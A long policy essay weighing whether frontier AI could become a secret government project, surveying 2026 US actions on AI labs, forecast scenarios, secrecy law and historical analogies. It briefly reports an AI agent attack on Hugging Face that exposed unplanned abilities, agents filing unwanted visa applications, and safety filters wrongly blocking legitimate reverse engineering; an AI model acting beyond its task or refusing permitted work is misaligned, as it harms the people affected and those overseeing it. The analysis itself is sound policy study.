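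The evidence fits the first explanation somewhat better, because Meta caught up quickly without any known theft. But both explanations imply that the kind of secrecy labs practiced up to 2026 extends a lead by only months. To keep a lead of years, a national project would need much stricter secrecy, and even that would only help if its rivals didn't make the same discoveries themselves.

### When four months could be enough

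A short lead would matter much more if AI did most AI research. In *AI 2027*, research is four times faster in March 2027, so a four-month lead contains 16 months of ordinary progress. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that is equivalent to about 4.6 times the computing power. By June research is ten times faster, and the same lead contains 40 months of ordinary progress, equivalent to about 46 times the computing power. Rivals would speed up too once they had similar AI, but they would still be four months behind.

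Aschenbrenner worries that a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make superintelligence safe, but thinks one or two years would provide a reasonable margin. He also fears that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and immediately start its own, erasing the American lead.

In 2026 there was some evidence that AI was taking over research tasks, but little evidence of a runaway lead. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for research led by Claude is its own rating. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that none of the models could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The models had particular trouble designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which are essential to AI research. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, so they may be further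 behind in automating research than in their general scores.

The best models rose from 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025 to 169 in September 2026, or about 18 points a year, compared with about 11 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 the following August. These rates depend heavily on which releases are compared, because the frontier moves in jumps. If AI had sharply accelerated research at the leading labs alone, their released models should have been pulling away from open ones. Raschka's figure of a three-month gap in December suggests that they weren't, although a lab could be keeping its fastest progress secret.

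### The four years between the bombs

The four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests are weak evidence that a secret AI project could get a lead of years, because secrecy about methods doesn't explain most of the Soviet delay. Spies had passed on the bomb's design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and plants to make plutonium. Its first reactor started in December 1946, four years after Fermi's.

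An AI developer that already has a large computing cluster can try a new method within weeks. It can also pay to use a competitor's model and train its own on the answers, whereas the Soviet Union could not buy an American bomb. American AI labs are also racing each other, while the Manhattan Project had no domestic rival.

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion when running models. A shortage of good chips could hold China back for years even if it knew every American method, and the United States can restrict chip sales without keeping anything secret.

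## What the US government took control of in 2026

In 2026 the American government began to restrict AI models as well as chips. Its actions affected how customers may use a model, who can access it, who may work on it, and what the labs research. The scenarios' secret projects depend on control over staff and research. A government that controls only use and access may have a lot of power over a lab, but the lab keeps control of its methods.

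### A fight over terms of use

In February Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum, and officials suggested they might use the Defense Production Act to force it to agree. The deadline passed at the end of the month without a deal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

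The threat and the label are hard to reconcile, because using the Defense Production Act would have implied that the military needed Claude, while the label implied that Claude was too risky to buy. Hegseth chose the label and applied it on March 3 under two procurement laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It agreed to put its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes, but kept the right to build in technical safeguards. The models would run only in the cloud, which keeps them off devices such as autonomous weapons. Some OpenAI engineers would work beside government staff on classified projects and would have to keep secrets, mostly about what the military does with the models. The announced terms gave the Pentagon no say in OpenAI's research.

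Anthropic sued over both uses of the label. In August a federal judge in California threw out one as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case is about an "adversary" who might compromise a military system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might do so.

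The appeals court's reasoning may matter more for research than the Pentagon's original demand. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivering it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. If how a lab trains its model can make it a security risk, the lab has a reason to train the model differently, unless it can do without military contracts.

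The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, said the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic might fall to zero by the end of the year while other agencies kept using Claude.

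### From early access to a gate

Officials shifted their focus from how AI models were used to how they were released after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give the model to more organizations, according to Westword. In early May CAISI, the government's AI testing center, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

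At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Companies can decline. The public knows that the review exists but not how it works, because the agencies test a model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

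On June 12 the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had unveiled days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Leicht (2026) says in *The Moonshot* that officials were mainly worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because these were the strongest tool they had at short notice. He thinks they hadn't seriously considered how the order would affect America's allies.

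American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. Unless it makes an exception, an order barring foreign nationals from accessing a model can therefore apply to the lab's own foreign employees as well as its customers. This was the closest the government came in the first half of 2026 to deciding who could work at a frontier lab. But as far as is publicly known, the order covered two finished models and didn't require Anthropic to vet, move or monitor its staff.

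Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of American organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5 was still offline, although it was supposed to be the safer version. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Stamos works for an AI security company, and officials may have had evidence he hadn't seen, but they didn't publish any.

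On the same day, June 26, OpenAI said that at the government's request it would release GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, which it didn't name. Reports differ on how much control the government had. According to O'Brien, the administration approved the customers, while a Reuters report carried by TechCentral said only that OpenAI shared their details with the authorities. Sam Altman's complaint that he didn't like "the government picking the customers" supports O'Brien's account.

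Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written an AI bill, objected that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." By July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described power over access as moving from the labs to the government, which was fair at the time. The government later approved a wide release of both companies' newest models, so it only delayed public access.

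### Rules that outsiders can't read

In August officials went over the finished testing framework with the labs but decided not to publish it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it.

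If that last rule applies to the lab's own employees, the framework briefly controls them as well as the model's release. This would resemble the silo in *AI 2027*, except that it would have a time limit and the model would be about to go on sale.

Officials hadn't explained how a company could become one of the "trusted partners" that get new models early, or whether foreign governments could qualify. The summary of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

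An opinion column in Semafor offers a less sinister explanation for the secrecy, that the government doesn't have much to hide yet. The vague definitions fit this. Publishing the benchmarks could also help labs tune their models to them, or give attackers ideas. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the rules for choosing partners.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, not early versions, so a lab may have used a model internally for months before its review. OpenBrain's agreement with Britain in *AI 2027* has a similar gap.

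### Money for an "AI Arsenal"

The Pentagon also wants to buy much more AI. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI and for a program that connects the military's sensors, weapons and commanders. Richmond reports in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* that $46.0 billion of this is for a multiyear "sovereign AI Arsenal" and for putting frontier models on the Pentagon's internal AI platform, GenAI.mil.

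"Sovereign" could mean the military would own models or data centers, but the platform suggests at least some of the money would pay for using models that companies have already built. The $46.0 billion is also modest by the industry's standards, at about 5 percent of what Anthropic alone has promised to pay under its contracts. It was only a request, whereas Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions.

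The Energy Department's Genesis Mission looks more like a state research project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data so that researchers can train AI models for science. The government controls some of this research, but it doesn't take over the work of the frontier labs. The program is public, private AI companies take part as partners, and its purpose is to speed up fields such as energy and materials science.

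### An accord and a task force

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), but the change gave officials no new powers.

The companies' commitments became more specific after a meeting on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by January 31, 2027. Neither deadline had passed by early December. The accord affects how labs supervise their own models, perhaps including unreleased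 ones. Outside auditors make a lab slightly less closed, but the announced commitments don't include publishing their findings.

In early October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the government's personnel director. The task force has 120 days to report to the president, until around the beginning of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites media reports that the task force's charter covers whether labs should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

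Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". In an interview covered in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he discussed how Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He said officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organizations and make sure it didn't happen again. Mandatory reports would give the government more information about the labs, but the public would learn more only if officials published them.

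The Justice Department started its own task force on November 5. Part of its job is to stop foreign governments and criminals from compromising American AI technology, which could lead to more investigations of people at the labs. It had not announced any rules for hiring or vetting them.

### A request to stop some research

The only reported attempt to restrict a lab's research came late in the year and concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and stored data secret. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged government agencies and businesses to move immediately to stronger encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, reports that AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. The NSA and two other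 federal offices said in a joint statement that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

A day later the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit future work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor either company had confirmed this, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The Times relied on unnamed sources, so its report is weaker evidence than a published order.

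If the report is true, the NSA wanted a compartment inside each company, with a government agency involved in its work. The request resembles the American physicists' voluntary controls on uranium papers in 1940. But the NSA's request covered one dangerous subject, cryptography, and left the labs free to keep working on everything else, including better AI. Even the cryptography work didn't become entirely secret, since Anthropic published some theoretical findings that same week.

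The table classifies the main steps of the year, leaving out Genesis because it began in 2025.

| Step in 2026 | What the government controlled or sought to control | Was it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain label for Anthropic, March | Military use | Yes, including the court cases |
| OpenAI's deal for classified networks, February | Military use | The deal was, but the work isn't |
| Order on early government access, June | Release, if labs take part | The order is, but the tests are classified |
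| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Access, possibly including staff | Yes, but not the evidence for it |
| Limited start of GPT-5.6, June | Release | Yes, but not the customers' names |
| Testing framework, August | Release, and access during the review | No, though details leaked |
| "AI Arsenal" request for fiscal 2027 | Military use and perhaps ownership | The request is |
| White House accord, September | Labs' own safety controls, voluntarily | Yes |
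| Super Intelligence Force, October | Nothing directly; it makes recommendations | Partly |
| NSA's reported request, autumn | Research on cryptography | No, until the press reported it |

### How the forecasts' dates compare

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both gave dates for what they expected, and some of those dates had arrived by early December 2026.

| Forecast | Expected | Situation in early December 2026 |
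|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: AI earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year and beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | The problem-solving has arrived in some fields, such as mathematics; the revenue is plausible, since Anthropic alone took in about $33 billion in nine months |
| American labs leak key AGI methods to China | By mid-2026 | Unknown |
| Washington turns somber and considers an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026/27 | The alarm came by May 2026, mostly about hacking |
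| The project starts and its core team moves to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign, but the period has only just begun |
| Widespread automation of office work, an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence | 2027/28 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*: China decides to nationalize AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign; Chinese companies still release competing models |
| The leading lab keeps its best model from the public | January 2027 | Happened early, in April 2026, but Anthropic announced the model |
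| The lab shows officials an unreleased model | February 2027 | Happened early, by June 2026 at the latest |
| The government adds security requirements to the lab's contract | February 2027 | Not yet due, though the August framework has storage rules |
| Staff who work on the models need security clearances | May to July 2027 | Not yet due, and no sign of it |
| The government wiretaps staff and plans to use the Defense Production Act | August 2027 | The threat to use the act came in February 2026; no sign of wiretaps |
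| Officials join a committee that oversees the lab | October 2027 | Not yet due; the accord's committees belong to the companies' own boards |

Officials became involved earlier than either scenario predicted, and for a different reason. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first approaches the government when its AI is already tripling the speed of algorithmic progress. In 2026, officials reacted to models that could find and exploit software flaws, and they used access rules to keep those abilities away from the wrong customers. Aschenbrenner had mentioned hacking as the kind of demonstration that might change minds in Washington. It did, but the result so far has been a review before release, not a national project.

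In February 2026 officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make one company accept the military's terms. The threat resembles the government's plan in *AI 2027* mainly because both involve the same law. That plan would use the act to give OpenBrain other companies' computing power.

The predicted steps that haven't happened are the ones that would close off the labs: clearances for staff, surveillance, and a move to secure sites. It would be unfair to count these as failed predictions before their dates. Those in *AI 2027* may also come late, because its writers have postponed their own timelines. The Chinese merger is overdue, but outsiders might not notice its early stages, because the companies could share ideas privately while still selling separate models.

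### Gates, or the first stage of a project?

The government appears to have taken control of access and left research to the companies. The June orders, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the August framework all fit this reading. Officials decided when a model could go on sale and sometimes who could buy it, while the researchers kept working for the same companies. This arrangement also lets the government keep a dangerous model from foreigners and get early access for itself without paying for data centers or persuading Congress to fund them.

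The NSA's request doesn't fit this reading, if the report of it is accurate. The June export order doesn't entirely fit either, if it kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from their own models. The appeals court has also accepted that how a company trains a model can justify excluding it from military contracts. So officials have some influence over research and staff, although in 2026 they mostly used it in narrow areas.

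Someone who expects a secret project can argue that the government's controls on AI labs are its first stage. The Manhattan Project also started with voluntary restrictions on a few dangerous topics, and the army took over two years later. In 2026, the government went from arguing about contracts in February to controlling releases in June and, apparently, asking labs to stop some research by the autumn. An intelligence official leads its AI task force, and its model tests are classified. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to join "voluntarily", so the lack of a formal takeover is only weak evidence against his prediction.

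Some events in 2026 weaken this argument. The government relaxed its restrictions on Anthropic's models within weeks and let OpenAI sell GPT-5.6 more widely. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord brings in outside auditors. A judge overturned part of the government's action against Anthropic. The company also sold shares to the public in November, which would make it harder to hide the company in a sealed project. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the companies' dealings with the administration.

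The access reading explains more of the year's events without assuming that officials had a plan. But a system of access controls could become part of a project later. It gives officials a list of the important models, practice at restricting them, and relationships with the people who build them, all of which would be useful in a takeover.

A well-hidden program would not appear in this record, just as most of Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. A program that trained its own frontier models today would be harder to hide, because it would need huge numbers of chips that the labs are also trying to buy, and researchers whose departures would attract attention. A small program could avoid both problems by adapting a lab's existing model on a classified network. OpenAI's engineers already work on classified projects for the Pentagon, and the public can't tell how extensive that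 work is. The NSA's request apparently went unreported for weeks, and there may have been other requests that nobody leaked.

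## What could bring secrecy back

A small classified program could already exist inside a commercial lab, but closing off a whole lab would be much harder. A company can decide on its own to withhold a model, but a merged national project would need money from Congress and would have to win over or defeat several very valuable companies.

### Four degrees of closure

| Degree | What stays hidden | What it requires | What stands in the way | What outsiders would see |
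|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld model | What the model can do, and perhaps that it exists | A decision by the company | Lost sales; competitors' releases | A long gap between releases |
| Company silo | The same, but also from most of the company's staff | Separate teams, computers and offices | Slower work; departures; questions from investors | Locked floors; computing costs that sales can't explain |
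| Cleared workforce under contract | Methods and plans too, from anyone without a clearance | A classified contract and government vetting | Foreign staff; a company that refuses | Job advertisements that require clearances; fewer papers |
| Merged project | Almost everything except that the project exists | Trillions of dollars, a secure site, and several companies' consent or compulsion | Shareholders, courts, customers and employees | Labs that stop competing; well-known researchers who disappear from public view |

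A lab can withhold a model without hiding it, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos Preview but kept it from the public. A silo like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027* is harder to run, because engineers outside it can't help when something breaks and colleagues notice when a team stops talking about its work.

Security clearances raise the penalties for talking. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement may be fired or sued, but someone who discloses classified information can go to prison. People with access to the most sensitive programs also agree to let the government review anything they write about their work, even after they leave. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, and took his earnings from a book, even though the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

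A government could set up a merged project of the kind Aschenbrenner (2024) forecasts without first going through the other three degrees, but it would find it easier to move the labs' staff into the project if it had already given them security clearances.

### What the law allows

No American law lets the president simply declare private AI research secret. Officials would have to combine several laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

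The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the government the most power over companies. It lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how the president could use the Act to create a single project without literally nationalizing the labs. The government would force companies to accept defense contracts and would take control of the supply of computing power. Companies outside the project would still exist, but they couldn't get enough chips to train a frontier model. The paper says a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but others dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

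There are good reasons to doubt it. The regulations for these orders let a supplier reject an order if it doesn't sell the product, or if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale or payment. A lab could argue that it sells access to models and has never sold the services of its research department. The Act originally let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills to prevent a strike, even during a war.

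In September 2026 President Trump said that the Defense Production Act and existing security laws already gave him the power to rein in AI threats. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that experts warned such tools had never been tested against frontier models. The Act was also due to expire that December unless Congress extended it. But presidents have often read it broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

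The government can use the Act to redirect chips and contracts, but the Act doesn't make anything classified. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. A training method that a lab developed with investors' money normally doesn't qualify. New work can qualify under a government contract that specifies which results are classified. The company must then use approved buildings and cleared staff, and if foreigners own much of the company, it must keep those owners away from the classified work. Bostrom's proposal to sell shares in AGI companies worldwide would make that harder.

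A lab can refuse a contract that would classify its methods, but no court appears to have decided whether the Defense Production Act could force the lab to accept one.

Deemed-export rules can keep foreign employees away from controlled technology without classifying it. They don't apply to permanent residents or people with asylum, so many of a lab's foreign employees could be unaffected. The rules also generally exempt published information, which gives a company that wants to avoid them a reason to publish. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, just before companies had to comply. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed that officials could still act against particular models.

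The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions that someone tries to patent. If a defense agency thinks that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret. An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and more than 5,000 orders are in force. Inventors can ask for compensation, and those who disobey can go to prison. The Act would do little to close off frontier AI, because labs keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them, which leaves the patent office nothing to review.

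The rule for nuclear weapons is much stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to decide what the law covered. A hydrogen bomb design has few civilian uses, while a better way to train a neural network may be useful to hospitals, banks and phone companies.

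### The hydrogen bomb article

The main court test of the "born secret" rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of debates about nuclear weapons. When *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, prepared to print his article, the government sued to stop it.

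American courts almost never allow prior restraint, the banning of a publication before it appears. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against *The Progressive*. He thought this case was different because the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed injunctions and because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

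The injunction held for about six months. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter containing much of the same information, and a newspaper in Madison printed it. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The appeals court never decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

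The government could therefore silence one magazine for a while, but it couldn't stop another amateur from reaching similar conclusions. It would have a weaker case against someone who published an AI method, because it has no comparable statute. But frontier labs mostly don't want to publish their best methods, so constitutional protection for publishing matters more to university researchers, open-weight developers and former employees who want to speak. Security clearances would take away much of the former employees' freedom to speak.

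### How cryptography escaped

Cryptography is a closer comparison than the bomb, because it consists of ideas that businesses want to use. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician there, found a practical method in 1973, and his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

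Outsiders found the same ideas without GCHQ's help. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA. GCHQ was six years ahead on the idea and about four on RSA, but it gained little from its lead because it didn't use the discovery at the time.

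The American National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's counterpart, worried that public research would make foreign messages harder to read. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing cryptography papers might break arms-export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Hellman still presented his group's work that October. He spoke for two of his students because Stanford's lawyer thought the students would be more vulnerable if the government prosecuted.

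In 1978, the patent office issued secrecy orders on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle. Davida and the Seattle group went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months. The NSA then offered to fund some academic cryptography. Adleman objected when he learned that the agency might fund part of his research, because he feared that it would also control what he could publish.

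The NSA finally got a voluntary system after a committee of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that researchers send the agency their papers before publication. Davida, who was on the committee, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the field kept growing.

Commercial demand made this growth hard to reverse. Banks needed to protect electronic payments, and in 1977 the government approved a public encryption standard based on an IBM design. Demand grew again in the 1990s, when people began typing credit card numbers into web browsers. American companies complained that export limits forced them to sell weak encryption while foreign competitors sold strong encryption. The government offered an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would have let officials recover users' keys, but few people bought it. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its limits on exporting commercial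 encryption.

Like cryptographic methods, AI methods are compact, outsiders can rediscover them, and many companies want the results. But people who buy encryption usually want experts to inspect the method, and both parties to a conversation have to use the same one. An AI lab can sell answers from its model without explaining how it trained the model. Commercial demand therefore pushed cryptographic methods into the open, but it mostly pushes AI labs to show what their models can do.

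Outsiders could also implement RSA on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model needs a huge number of chips that a government can track and restrict. But secrecy is harder for the government now because private labs make many of the most important discoveries, whereas GCHQ discovered the ideas first and could choose to keep them secret. When the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their cryptography research in 2026, it was asking them to hide work that the agency hadn't done.

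### Three shocks

A proven theft of model weights would make the danger of espionage hard to dismiss and give the government a strong reason to require clearances and secure data centers for the next model. These measures might come too late to protect the stolen model, since a lab can't take back a copy. The government would also first have to learn of the theft, which the lab might prefer to keep quiet, and convince others that a particular country was responsible.

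*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a late-2026 scandal at the chip company Nvidia that partly tested how Washington reacts to suspected espionage. In its account, chief executive Jensen Huang admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned, then returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Members of both parties called for investigations and stricter controls on chip exports, but none of the reported responses involved taking over an AI lab. The case suggests that officials would turn first to the controls they already have, though stolen model weights might provoke a stronger reaction, since Nvidia sells chips and doesn't train the leading models.

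A lab will withhold a model that seems too dangerous to release, but the danger is often a better reason to control access than to hide the model's existence. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because the model ran on computers it controlled. Keeping the model's name secret would have added little protection. A lab has more reason to hide a model if rivals would learn from an announcement which dangerous ability to pursue, or if other people's computers have flaws that nobody has had time to fix.

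A war over Taiwan would change much more at once. TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. If a war or blockade stopped shipments, the chips already in American data centers would become scarce military resources. The president would have a much stronger argument for allocating computing power under the Defense Production Act. Courts also tend to defer to the government in wartime, and employees who would refuse to join a peacetime project might volunteer.

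Even in a war, the government might only take over computing power for military use and let researchers stay where they are. It could also decide that the economy needs AI services too much to cut off customers. A war makes a merged project more plausible mainly because it weakens many obstacles at once, while a spy scandal or a frightening model leaves most of them in place.

### When AI does most of the research

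Secrecy would also get easier if AI did most AI research, as in *AI 2027*, because fewer people would know the methods, making leaks less likely. The lab could also stop publishing results, since it would no longer need to attract as many researchers.

But outsiders can detect an automated lab in other ways. It needs large data centers, which use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power stations, and local officials may have to approve the construction. From these signs, outsiders can estimate how much computing power a project has, but they learn hardly anything about its methods. If a lab keeps adding data centers while its customers get little more to use, outsiders can also infer that it is using many of the chips itself.

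Suppliers know even more, because they learn how many chips, transformers or turbines a project ordered and when it needs them. Those with shareholders may also have to disclose a large contract. A government can tell a supplier to keep quiet, as the US government told National Carbon in 1942, but suppliers are now more numerous and spread across more countries, and some also work for the project's rivals.

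AI agents may expose a secret project. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they revealed abilities that OpenAI hadn't planned to show anyone. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because safety restrictions on some leading closed models wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. A lab that runs secret agents can't count on controlling the tools that others use to trace them.

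Agents also complicate the idea that few would need to know. Thousands of copies of a research model might each have access to a lab's newest methods. Because the copies share the same weaknesses, a way to trick or steal from one of them may work on the rest. Disconnecting the data center from outside networks would reduce this danger but also keep the agents from using outside software and data.

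Automation therefore helps most with secrets that now leave in people's heads, and does less to hide a project's size.

### Who would resist

Clearances are a problem for a lab with many foreign employees. The government normally grants them only to citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have rare skills. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, about as many of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China as in the United States. Some, but not all, of those with Chinese degrees have since become American citizens. An article in Lawfare that criticizes Aschenbrenner's forecast argues that nationalizing labs or limiting the role of foreign researchers could stifle the innovation needed to solve AI's hardest problems. Excluded researchers could also take their knowledge to other countries. Excluding them would harm a lab less once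 AI did most of its research, as in *AI 2027*.

Money is a problem mainly for a merged project. A lab under a classified contract can keep selling its other models, but a project that stopped selling would need someone else to pay for its chips. Anthropic alone has promised its suppliers almost $900 billion. If the government took over Anthropic, the U.S. Constitution would require it to pay the shareholders, who valued the company at around $2 trillion when its shares began trading. The government could avoid that payment by leaving ownership unchanged and controlling contracts and chips, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests. Shareholders might still sue, arguing that a company forbidden to sell its best product has lost most of its value.

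Employees have stopped powerful people before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. These employees could easily find other work in AI, and many at OpenAI also had valuable shares to protect. A merged project that controlled most of the chips would leave employees fewer other places to work, so their threats to quit would be much weaker.

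Foreign rivals would gain customers if American labs stopped selling their best models. Moonshot claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 consistently outperforms some closed frontier models in some categories. Companies that had built products on American AI could switch to models like it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories would probably object to a closed project for similar commercial reasons, although a war could change their minds.

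Congress may be another obstacle. Lau and colleagues describe how the new Democratic majorities plan to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Hearings would make a secret deal between a lab and the administration more likely to come out. But members of Congress can hold closed hearings and approve classified budgets, so more oversight doesn't necessarily mean the public learns more.

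### China restricts its researchers

China already restricts AI researchers much more tightly than the United States does. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, top staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before they travel abroad. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state companies this way, but applying the rule to private companies is unusual. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, so a junior researcher could be on the list.

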